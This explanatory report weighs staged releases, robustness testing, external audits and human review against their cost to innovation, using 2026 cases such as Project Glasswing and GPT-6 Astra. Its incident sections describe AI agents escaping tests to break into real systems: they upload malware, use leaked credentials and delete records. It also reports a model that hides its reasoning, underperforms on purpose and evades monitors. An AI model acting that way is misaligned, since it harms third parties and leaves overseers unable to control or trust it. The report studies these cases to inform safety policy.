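# Slower releases, robustness testing, external audits and human review as ways to limit harm from AI, and what they cost innovation

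## The four strategies and the harms they are meant to prevent

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text, images and other data to do many kinds of tasks, such as answering medical questions and writing software. Companies build products around these models. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. The skills that make these products useful also make them capable of harm, and researchers, governments and some developers want companies to take precautions. Four often proposed precautions are releasing new models more slowly, testing how well they work under stress and attack, letting outsiders check them, and having people review what they decide or do.

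The debate is mostly about frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. It focuses on these models partly because they are new, so their risks are the least understood.

### One model's path from training to everyday use

Each precaution acts at particular points in a model's life. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers first train a model on data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, then refine it for the behaviour they want. Staff start to use the model inside the company, and testers probe it. A limited group of outsiders gets access, then everyone does, and the model goes into everyday use, with updates along the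 way. The release cycle is the sequence from training to general availability, and the time it takes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) quotes Google's account of its own cycle, which runs from internal testing to trusted outside testers to a small share of its users.

In practice, developers go back and forth between refining a model and testing it, and internal use has no agreed definition. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects several company definitions, including Meta's, which covers models that only its own personnel can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) instead asks whether a model does privileged work for its developer, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can also use it. On this definition, internal use continues alongside public use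 after release, so a precaution that applies only on release day does not cover it.

Slowing a release means lengthening the time between training and general availability. A company can hold a model back altogether, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), or it can stage the release, giving access first to a few users or for a few uses and widening it as evidence comes in. Staging helps because the developer can still change its mind. Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so its developer has to learn most of what it hopes to learn before release.

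Robustness testing checks whether a system still behaves acceptably under unusual inputs, changed conditions and deliberate attack. Much of it is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail. They often target the model's safeguards, which are measures, such as trained refusals or filters, that stop it from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. A method of getting past safeguards is called a jailbreak. Most robustness testing happens between training and release, but an update can invalidate earlier results and mean testers have to start again.

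An external audit is a check of a developer's systems, practices and claims by an outside body with access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments rely instead on published information and on products anyone can use. They want auditors to see inside models, read governance records and interview staff, and to cover internal use as well as public products. They also want audits to continue after release, since a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

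Human review, also called keeping a "human in the loop", requires a person to approve each decision an AI system proposes before it takes effect. A company can require this during internal use or testing, but it applies mainly to everyday use, where a doctor, loan officer or programmer signs off. Its weakness is that reviewers may be slow and may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

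| Strategy | When it acts | What it needs | What it slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower or staged release | Between testing and general release | Control over who has access; someone with the authority to say no | The public's access to the new model |
| Robustness testing | Late training to release, and again after updates | Skilled or automated attackers, computing time, close access to the model | The release, if testers find a flaw that needs fixing |
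| External audit | Any stage, including internal use | Non-public information, independent experts, standards to check against | Staff who answer the auditors; the release, if it waits for the findings |
| Human review | Before each decision or action takes effect | Reviewers with time, knowledge and the power to refuse | Every decision or action under review |

### Misuse, mistakes and unauthorised actions

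Which precaution helps depends on where the harm comes from. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort harms by asking who, if anyone, means badly. In misuse it is the user, who tells the system to do something harmful against the developer's wishes. In a mistake nobody means badly, and the system causes harm without recognising it. They call it misalignment when the system knowingly goes against what its developer intended. (They add structural risks, which arise between many people, companies and systems with no single one at fault, and which a lone developer can do little about.)

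Misalignment is a hard category to use in practice because it depends on what a model "knew". Unauthorised action, meaning anything a model does without permission from someone entitled to give it, is easier to observe.

**Misuse.** Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how people used the company's Claude models for fraud, spying, cyberattacks and other purposes. One subscriber used Claude to do the engineering work for a surveillance platform that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic judged that the subscriber was a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service.

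A staged release that admitted only vetted users might have kept the consultant out, at least for a while. Red-teaming can show how easily someone gets such work past the safeguards, and an auditor can check whether the company watches for abuse as closely as it claims. Human approval is close to useless here if the user does the approving, because the consultant would have approved every step. Review helps against misuse only when the reviewer answers to someone other than the user, for instance when the developer's staff look through suspicious sessions.

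**Mistakes.** Bengio and colleagues describe a medical setting in which models that scored well on standard tests still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers during more than 300,000 real interactions, without anyone attacking them. Human review is most naturally suited to this kind of harm, because a clinician who reads each answer before it reaches a patient can catch such errors. Testing and staged deployment also fit, and Shah and colleagues list staged deployment among their main remedies for mistakes, along with keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. Auditors can check a developer's claims about reliability. Delaying a release helps only if someone uses the time to lower the model's error rate.

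**Unauthorised actions.** In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during the company's pre-release cybersecurity tests. The models were told to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where most Python programmers get software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database.

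Delaying public release would not have prevented any of this harm, because it occurred during testing. An audit limited to public products would also have missed it, which is a fair argument for the wider scope that Brundage and colleagues propose. A person who had to approve each action could have refused the upload. But that person would have had to approve a great many actions, because the test runs in these incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human input between actions.

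Whether an incident counts as a mistake or an unauthorised action can also change after the event. In another of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real and assumed the exercise covered it. In July Anthropic had called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness. The label affects the remedy, because an operational failure calls for better-sealed test environments, while recklessness calls for changes to the model's training. Anthropic is now working on both.

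### What it means for a precaution to work

The harm a precaution prevents is H₀ − H₁, where H₀ is the harm that would happen without it and H₁ is the harm that would happen with it, over the same period and with everything else equal. Only one of the two ever happens, so the difference can't be measured directly.

In an invented example, a filter refuses 1,000 requests for help with fraud in a month. Of these, 600 come from novelists, bank employees and curious people who would never have defrauded anyone, 300 from fraudsters who then get the same help from a different model, and 100 from fraudsters who give up. The filter stops only the last 100, but its log would record 1,000 refusals even if all 400 fraudsters had gone elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that some companies apply the same reasoning to whole models, judging a release by its "marginal risk", which is how much it adds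 to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose.

Prevented harm leaves no record, and records of harm that did happen are incomplete. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 27 reported cyberattacks with stated or suspected AI use for 2024 and 177 for 2026 up to mid-November. The database includes a warning that these are counts of what people noticed and wrote up. The rise may reflect more attacks, more attackers using AI, or more investigators looking for it. Developers have strengthened many safeguards over the same years, but the two trends don't show that safeguards cause attacks or fail to stop them. Developers can also miss harm involving their own models. One of the four Claude incidents took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 test transcripts had missed it.

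Most of the evidence about precautions measures intermediate results, such as the number of flaws testers find or the hours an expert needs to produce a jailbreak. Finding a flaw prevents harm only if the developer fixes it, an attacker would otherwise have discovered and used it, and that attacker has no equally good way to attack left. A count of flaws does not show whether these conditions are met. A low count is not reassuring in itself either, since testers with little time or access miss flaws.

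The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models with methods ranging from automatically graded question sets to simulated computer networks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes these methods. Human uplift studies come closest to a real comparison because they measure how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. That difference limits what withholding the model could prevent, but the studies do not show how many people would seriously attempt the task. The institute cautions that its evaluations do not capture every factor in real-world impact.

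This difficulty varies across the four strategies. For human review, researchers can give the same set of decisions to people with and without an AI system's advice, or to a system with and without a reviewer, and compare the errors. They can't make the same comparison for slower releases, because a frontier model can't be both released to the world and held back from it. Claims about slower releases therefore rest more heavily on argument, and on cases where a delay gave someone time to fix a known problem. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for better proof may mean the rules come after the damage.

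### Four kinds of cost, and who bears them

The costs are easier to see than the benefits, though they come in forms that don't add up neatly.

The most obvious drawback is delay. When a useful model is released three months late, people lose three months of use, and the loss is greater for better models. Human review also delays each decision by minutes or days.

Developers spend money and computing on test runs, auditors' fees and filters that check a model's inputs and outputs every time someone uses it. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and the higher levels require more time and money because the auditors take less on the company's word.

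These strategies also take staff away from other work, and money does not readily make up for the lost time. The people who can explain a training run to an auditor, or fix a flaw that a red team has found, are often those who would otherwise be building the next model.

Safeguards and reviewers also produce false positives, which are harmless requests or actions that they wrongly stop, like the novelist's question in the invented case above. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can hinder valuable safety research when they cut off users they suspect of misuse. Sealing an AI agent off from the outside world limits the damage it can do, but it also stops the agent from doing some of the jobs people want it for.

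Any of these precautions can hold back innovation by delaying or preventing useful products, research or applications. The size of the loss can differ for the developer and for society. A developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, which adds pressure to release sooner. Society may lose little from the same delay if those customers get a comparable product from the rival, since the revenue only moves from one company to another. But society may also lose more than the developer's accounts include, because a hospital that could have used the model has to wait, as do its patients.

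Much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, such as the people whose phones the platform in Mali monitored, who were never Anthropic's customers. A company that skips a precaution therefore saves money while others bear most of the risk. Audits can instead benefit others at the developer's expense, because one developer pays for a check that saves thousands of customers from each having to investigate the model.

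## How slowing a release reduces harm

Delaying a model's release reduces harm only if people use the time well. The developer can look for flaws in the model and its safeguards and fix them. People who will have to defend against the model's abilities can prepare, for instance by repairing software that it could help criminals break into. The developer can also give a small group early access to see how the model behaves in real work before everyone has it.

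"Slowing down" can mean four decisions. Pausing training temporarily stops a model from gaining new abilities and from acting during training, when it may be running code and using tools. Delaying internal use keeps a company's staff and software from running a model until the controls around it are good enough. A staged release gives a few outsiders access first, and a delayed general release makes all outsiders wait.

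### GPT-2, an early staged release

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it, because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. It let anyone download the model's four sizes, but released them one at a time: 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In May it also published samples written by all four sizes, including the two it was still holding back. Researchers could use these to train people and programs to recognise machine-written text, and to look for bias, before the strongest version was out.

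OpenAI released the smaller versions of GPT-2 first because it could not recall the model's weights once they were public. Each stage therefore gave evidence about a weaker model than the next one. Companies that run models on their own servers now usually give the full-strength model to a few people first. This gives them evidence about the model they plan to release widely, but the early users may be very different from the later ones.

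Nobody can tell whether those nine months prevented any harm, because GPT-2 was weak by later standards and might have done little damage whatever the release schedule.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the head start for defenders

Most software contains vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker make it do something its owner doesn't want. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and a patch is a repair. On April 7, 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits that the company decided not to release it to the public. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that Anthropic instead set up a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and 40 other organisations access to the model to search critical software for flaws. Anthropic also provided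 $100 million of free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Defenders were meant to get the tool before attackers had anything like it, so that they could find security flaws first. Just Security considers this approach unusually well suited to hacking, because finding a flaw that an attacker could use also shows a programmer what to fix. If a model helped people design a biological virus, there would be no fix as quick.

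Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but at least one group got in without permission through one of the company's vendors. The head start also went only to those organisations. Just Security points to schools, hospitals and utilities, which often can't afford good security and run old systems that have no patches, and to European governments, which had very little access.

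By May 22 the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. In October, Anthropic reported that Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, based on a survey of only some of the partners, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Neither total comes with a count of how many vulnerabilities the partners fixed.

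Fixes are easier to count in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 of these projects. Normally, a security firm reproduces a suspected flaw and judges its severity, someone reports it to the maintainers, the maintainers write and publish a patch, and users install it. By May 22, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 suspected flaws as high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real, but they agreed with the severity rating in only 1,094 cases. Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers about 530 high or critical flaws, and that they had patched 75.

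Those 75 patches are a poor baseline for later counts because they cover only the more serious flaws. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May totals for all severities to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published the same totals for November 2.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
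| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled in just over five months, but the backlog tripled. Some of the backlog isn't dangerous, because some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it and some reports are false alarms. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports to maintainers without an independent check. The number of patches may also overstate the programme's success, since a patch protects only people who install it, and Anthropic doesn't count installations. In May, several maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

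In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also found it suspicious that almost none of the vulnerabilities in the data had a patch, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

Anthropic partly answers the complaint about details by keeping a public ledger with a hash of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a string of characters computed from the flaw's description, and changing the description would change the hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, outsiders can check that they match. But the ledger covers only open-source software. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that it never includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly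 patch in their own products. Outsiders therefore can't check the biggest claims for the programme, including most of the 129,000.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) draws a much harsher conclusion from the ledger. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 fixes in November, 15 more than in September. Anthropic counted 629, and Cornelißen traced the gap to a difference in method. VulnCheck counted ledger entries marked "fixed", while Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Anthropic's count rose from 421 to 629 over the same two months, so patching hadn't stalled.

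VulnCheck has stronger evidence about the quality of the reports. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, its researcher Patrick Garrity (2026) looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports and decided that 19 described no vulnerability. He confirmed six, all of low severity. Each false alarm takes up some of the time that the delay was supposed to give maintainers.

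The test of a slower release is whether attackers do less damage. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities whose discovery is credited to Anthropic, or about 0.5%. Just Security puts the historical share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit at 5 or 6%. These flaws are recent and attackers may still exploit them, so the gap doesn't prove that defenders' head start worked. VulnCheck thinks the low number suggests that the danger was never as great as Anthropic claimed. Brinqa, another security company, found in its August data that discoveries had risen sharply all year without a matching rise in attacks on flaws previously unknown to the software's makers. Either a successful head start or an exaggerated threat could explain this pattern.

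### How long the head start lasted

Defenders lose their head start when attackers can get an equally good tool elsewhere. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, trailed frontier models by four to seven months. If that gap held, attackers could have expected to download a model comparable to Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. At the start of November, 88% of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software had no known patch.

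The gap may be larger or smaller than it appears. In a joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3, a larger Chinese open-weight model from July, did better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the newest frontier models at hacking. But some of what Mythos could do was already available. The researcher Niels Provos reproduced some of its findings by connecting older Claude models, which anyone could pay to use, to a harness (software that gives a model tools, memory and a workspace).

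Provos's result supports Schneier's doubt about whether Mythos was special. It also makes the delay look less useful, since Anthropic was withholding an ability that attackers could partly assemble themselves. But attackers who find a flaw must still turn it into a working exploit, and Just Security argues that Mythos stood out mainly because it could do this by itself, perhaps within minutes or hours, while human experts need a lot of time. If that is right, public models with a good harness could give defenders much of the benefit while attackers still lacked the most dangerous ability.

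Aspen Digital concludes that the US government should put more effort into getting tools and expert help to defenders, and less into restricting models that will soon have open-weight equivalents. It is hard to disagree with giving defenders more help, but the value of restricting models depends on how quickly defenders can use the extra time. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high or critical flaw that Mythos found. Even a four-month delay is therefore valuable to them once a good report arrives, though it does little for a hospital whose software nobody maintains any more.

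Anthropic later extended access to these abilities beyond the original partners. It released a safer version of Mythos in June, and in October it opened a scheme with three tiers of access for vetted security workers. The staged release has become a lasting system for deciding who may use which abilities. The Hacker News gives results for one model in the scheme, Claude Opus 5.5, on 50 hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for ordinary users. They blocked 46 in the tier for defensive work and none in the tier for authorised attack testing, where the model completed 34.

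### GPT-5.6 and a thirteen-day preview

Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that on June 26 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers whom the US government had cleared. The Trump administration had asked for this because of the model's hacking capabilities. Two weeks earlier, export controls had led Anthropic to take two of its models offline. OpenAI agreed to the limited preview but objected to making this kind of process the "long-term default".

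The preview lasted 13 days. OpenAI had already used 700,000 GPU hours to attack its own model (a GPU hour is one specialised chip running for an hour), and planned two more weeks of testing by people. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the model. The White House then cleared it, and general release followed on July 9. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, mentions technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives, but doesn't report that these revealed any flaws or led OpenAI to make any changes.

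In September, OpenAI wrote that it had given GPT-5.6 better filters and wider protection against universal jailbreaks, which get past safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests. It did not say whether any of that work was done during the preview. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, refused only 59% of requests in the company's own set of hacking-related jailbreaks. Filters outside the model would have stopped some of the others, and OpenAI may have discovered some of these jailbreaks after July, but the model itself was still fairly easy to jailbreak after the preview.

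Part of the difficulty is that customers whom a government has cleared are among the people least likely to misuse a model. They can show that it makes mistakes in real work or refuses reasonable requests, but a bank's security team won't try to make it attack a power station. OpenAI had to rely on red teams for evidence about misuse, and red teams can work without customers. The preview probably did more to reassure officials and keep the model away from hostile users for two weeks than to show how those users would behave.

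Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan object that the government was improvising a licensing system with no published criteria and no way to appeal. Their complaint is mainly about fairness, but the lack of criteria also affects safety, because a developer that doesn't know what would satisfy the officials can't tell which problem to work on while it waits.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave more detail about its next delay, which affected Astra, a model it was still developing. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for handling dangerous abilities, a model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber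 capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, moved risky testing into isolated environments with limited network access, and set up monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason.

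OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, describes a two-week pause in certain frontier training, including some of Astra's. The pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI used the two weeks to isolate its training systems better, add monitoring and raise its standards for the models' behaviour. It then resumed smaller-scale work. OpenAI delayed larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scores on its attempts, for longer. It restarted the largest on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments when it published the account.

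GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. Even then, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, with other defenders to follow. In all, OpenAI combined a training pause, limits on internal use, a delayed general release and staged access to those abilities.

The clearest gain from those weeks was that OpenAI learned more about what Astra could do. In early August it could not rule out that the model belonged in the worst category, and by September 1 it had concluded that it did. In assessments led by experts, the model built a chain of exploits that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. In another test, on recently published flaws in a browser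 component, it found and used two unreported flaws. A release in early August would have given the public access to those abilities before the company knew whether the model had them.

OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the set of jailbreaks on which GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Another test gave each model very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. With its usual safeguards off, Sol attacked those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

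These figures compare two different models, so they can't show what the delay achieved. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, which began with the choice of data for its initial training. Much of that work must have come before August 7. To measure the delay's effect, one would want to run the same jailbreaks on the August 7 and September 3 versions of Astra, and neither September announcement includes that comparison. The refusal score also means that the model did not refuse roughly one request in twelve, and an attacker can try more than once.

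The delay left one problem unsolved. Developers often watch a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, for signs that it is about to misbehave. OpenAI found this harder to do with Astra than with Sol, because Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It released Astra with extra monitoring, but that monitoring relies partly on checking the model's reasoning, so the same weakness could make it less effective.

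OpenAI warned that its stronger safeguards would also sometimes slow, pause or stop users' legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking.

### Where a delay stops helping

Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether anyone is using the extra time a delay provides. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it promised a report within 90 days that would recommend changes to security practice. Organisations without access to Mythos could have used that advice, but according to Brinqa the report had missed its second deadline by August. A delay is easier to judge if the developer names the condition that will end it. OpenAI came closer to doing this than the government did with GPT-5.6, because it tied the August 28 restart to new security requirements. However, OpenAI itself decided whether it had met them.

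Even a well-used delay may not be enough if flaws are found faster than they are fixed. Aspen Digital cites figures showing that attackers now exploit a vulnerability, on average, less than a day after it becomes public. Meanwhile, the median time to fully resolve flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack has risen from 32 to 43 days. Attackers can also use a published patch to locate the flaw it fixes, so a burst of discoveries can leave anyone slow to install patches worse off for a while.

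Repair speed depends heavily on who owns the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for businesses in the spring, its users patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with a publicly available Claude model, mostly because they were fixing their own software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports an even larger clean-up inside Anthropic. Open-source projects have far fewer known patches, at 629, but they run on volunteers and the counts cover different kinds of flaw. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security. The credits pay for computing, which may help maintainers sort reports and draft patches, but Anthropic has repeatedly said that the shortage is of people to check the results. Maintainers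 may soon have less time, because Anthropic plans from January 2027 to allow 30 days before it discloses the more serious flaws, instead of the usual 90.

The hardest limit to overcome is that slowing a release does not prevent harm from models the public never sees. An OpenAI agent that had escaped from the company's own test was active inside Hugging Face's systems between July 9 and July 13. GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9, after two weeks in which officials had concentrated on who outside OpenAI could use it. No restriction on customers would have stopped the agent.

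This problem has become more pressing as the gap between internal and public models has grown. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Mills's sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot examine the models, so it is hard to judge how widespread these views are. But the claim about hidden reasoning is consistent with what OpenAI published about Astra.

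Employees and researchers are now debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some would still offer narrower products to businesses and scientists, while others want to stop training new models altogether. Keeping a model internal prevents criminals from misusing it, provided nobody steals it or gets in through a vendor. But the model can still take unauthorised actions, possibly with access to the company's own code and computers. The developer also loses the evidence outside users would have provided, and outsiders lose most of their chance to check the developer's claims.

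Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility starts in training, and cited a recent model whose initial training it had delayed to allow for more security work. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's delay came early enough to affect what happens inside the company, but a slower release by OpenAI would help there only if the new requirements also apply to the models its staff already use.

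## How long a delay is worth its cost

Each extra month of delay usually reduces the harm from a release by less than the month before, while the cost keeps adding up. At some point another month costs more than the harm it prevents. A simple formula gives that point, but nobody knows the right numbers to put into it for a real model.

### A formula for the best delay

Suppose a developer expects a model to cause harm worth H dollars if it releases the model today. After t months of waiting, the expected harm falls to H·e^(−kt), where e is about 2.718 and k measures how fast the work done in that time reduces harm. At k = 0.5, each month removes about 39% of the harm that remains. Each month also costs c dollars in lost use and revenue. The developer wants to make this total as small as possible:

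H·e^(−kt) + ct

Waiting a little longer prevents harm at a rate of kH·e^(−kt) a month and costs c a month. The best moment to release comes when the two are equal:

t* = (1/k)·ln(kH/c)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If kH is no greater than c, any delay costs more than it saves, so the best delay is zero.

The table uses invented numbers, with H at $1,000 million and c at $100 million a month.

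| Months of delay | Cost of delay ($ million) | Total if k = 0.5 | Total if k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 707 | 1,051 |
| 2 | 200 | 568 | 1,105 |
| 3.2 | 320 | 522 | 1,172 |
| 6 | 600 | 650 | 1,341 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,007 | 1,607 |

At k = 0.5, the best delay is about 3.2 months. The developer still expects $202 million of harm with that delay, but a longer one would cost more than the harm it prevented. Small errors in timing don't matter much, since releasing after two months costs only $46 million more than the ideal. A ten-month delay has about the same total cost as no delay, counting the expected harm.

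At k = 0.05, the first month of delay prevents only $49 million of harm and costs $100 million, so immediate release is better than any delay. The model still isn't safe, because the expected harm from immediate release is $1,000 million. The formula is based on the assumption that the developer will eventually release the model, but if the benefits are worth less than the harm, canceling would be better.

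The best delay is not very sensitive to the expected harm, H. Doubling H at k = 0.5 adds only 1.4 months. Very productive work (a high k) also shortens the delay, because at k = 2 the developer has done most of what is worth doing after a month and a half. With these values of H and c, the formula never gives a delay longer than 3.7 months, whatever k is.

### How much safety a month buys

Of the three numbers, k is the hardest to estimate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Gan imagines a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival can't catch up.

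In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If a company put all its computing power into that research, each halving would take 2.9 months (a k of about 0.24), and the work would take just over 17 of the 30 months available. But if the research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can both stay under the ceiling and finish in 30 months. The inputs are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and an error of a factor of two would not be surprising.

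A delay also has to be put to good use. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, considers a rule that makes developers freeze a finished model for a fixed period before releasing it. Competing developers respond by finishing earlier, and the public gets a worse model. This result depends on nothing else improving during the freeze. But other people can use that time to repair their software, as Project Glasswing's partners did.

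Waiting can carry its own risks. Gan separates the danger of operating a model, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a more capable one. If staff keep using an unreleased model during a delay, the developer should add the risk of that use to c.

### When a rival releases first

Suppose that, in the k = 0.5 example, a rival releases an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards in month 2. Anyone who wants to misuse such a model can then use the rival's.

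If defenders spent those two months repairing software, their work protects against both models. The expected harm has fallen to $368 million, and further delay by one developer will not reduce it. Releasing in month 2 gives a total of $568 million, while waiting until month 3.2 adds $120 million for no benefit. If the developer spent the two months on its own safeguards instead, even that delay may have done little to reduce harm, because attackers can choose the rival's unprotected model.

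Waiting longer can still prevent some harm, such as wrong medical answers to the developer's own users, and society may lose less from the delay once people can use the rival's product.

Besides turning to rivals, people can get substitutes for a withheld model through theft, leaks or intermediaries. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who lack such routes. In the paper's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to get an adequate substitute, while ordinary defenders need 1.43. Releasing the model would then add more to the defenders' expected abilities than to those attackers', if it is equally useful to both. But release adds most to casual attackers, who had no other way to get a substitute, so Commey doesn't conclude that release is always better.

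It also matters who has the model during the wait. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) simulates a contest in which attackers and defenders upgrade at the same time from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Claude Mythos Preview. The defenders' position barely changes, because it depends mostly on whether their model is better than the attackers'. This favours giving defenders early access over withholding a model from everyone.

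### Learning about harm before and after adoption

The formula treats the size of the danger as known. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their model, the new technology makes output grow faster than the old one does, but it may lead to a "disaster". Every industry using it would then suffer damage in proportion to the technology's capabilities, and some industries could not switch back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

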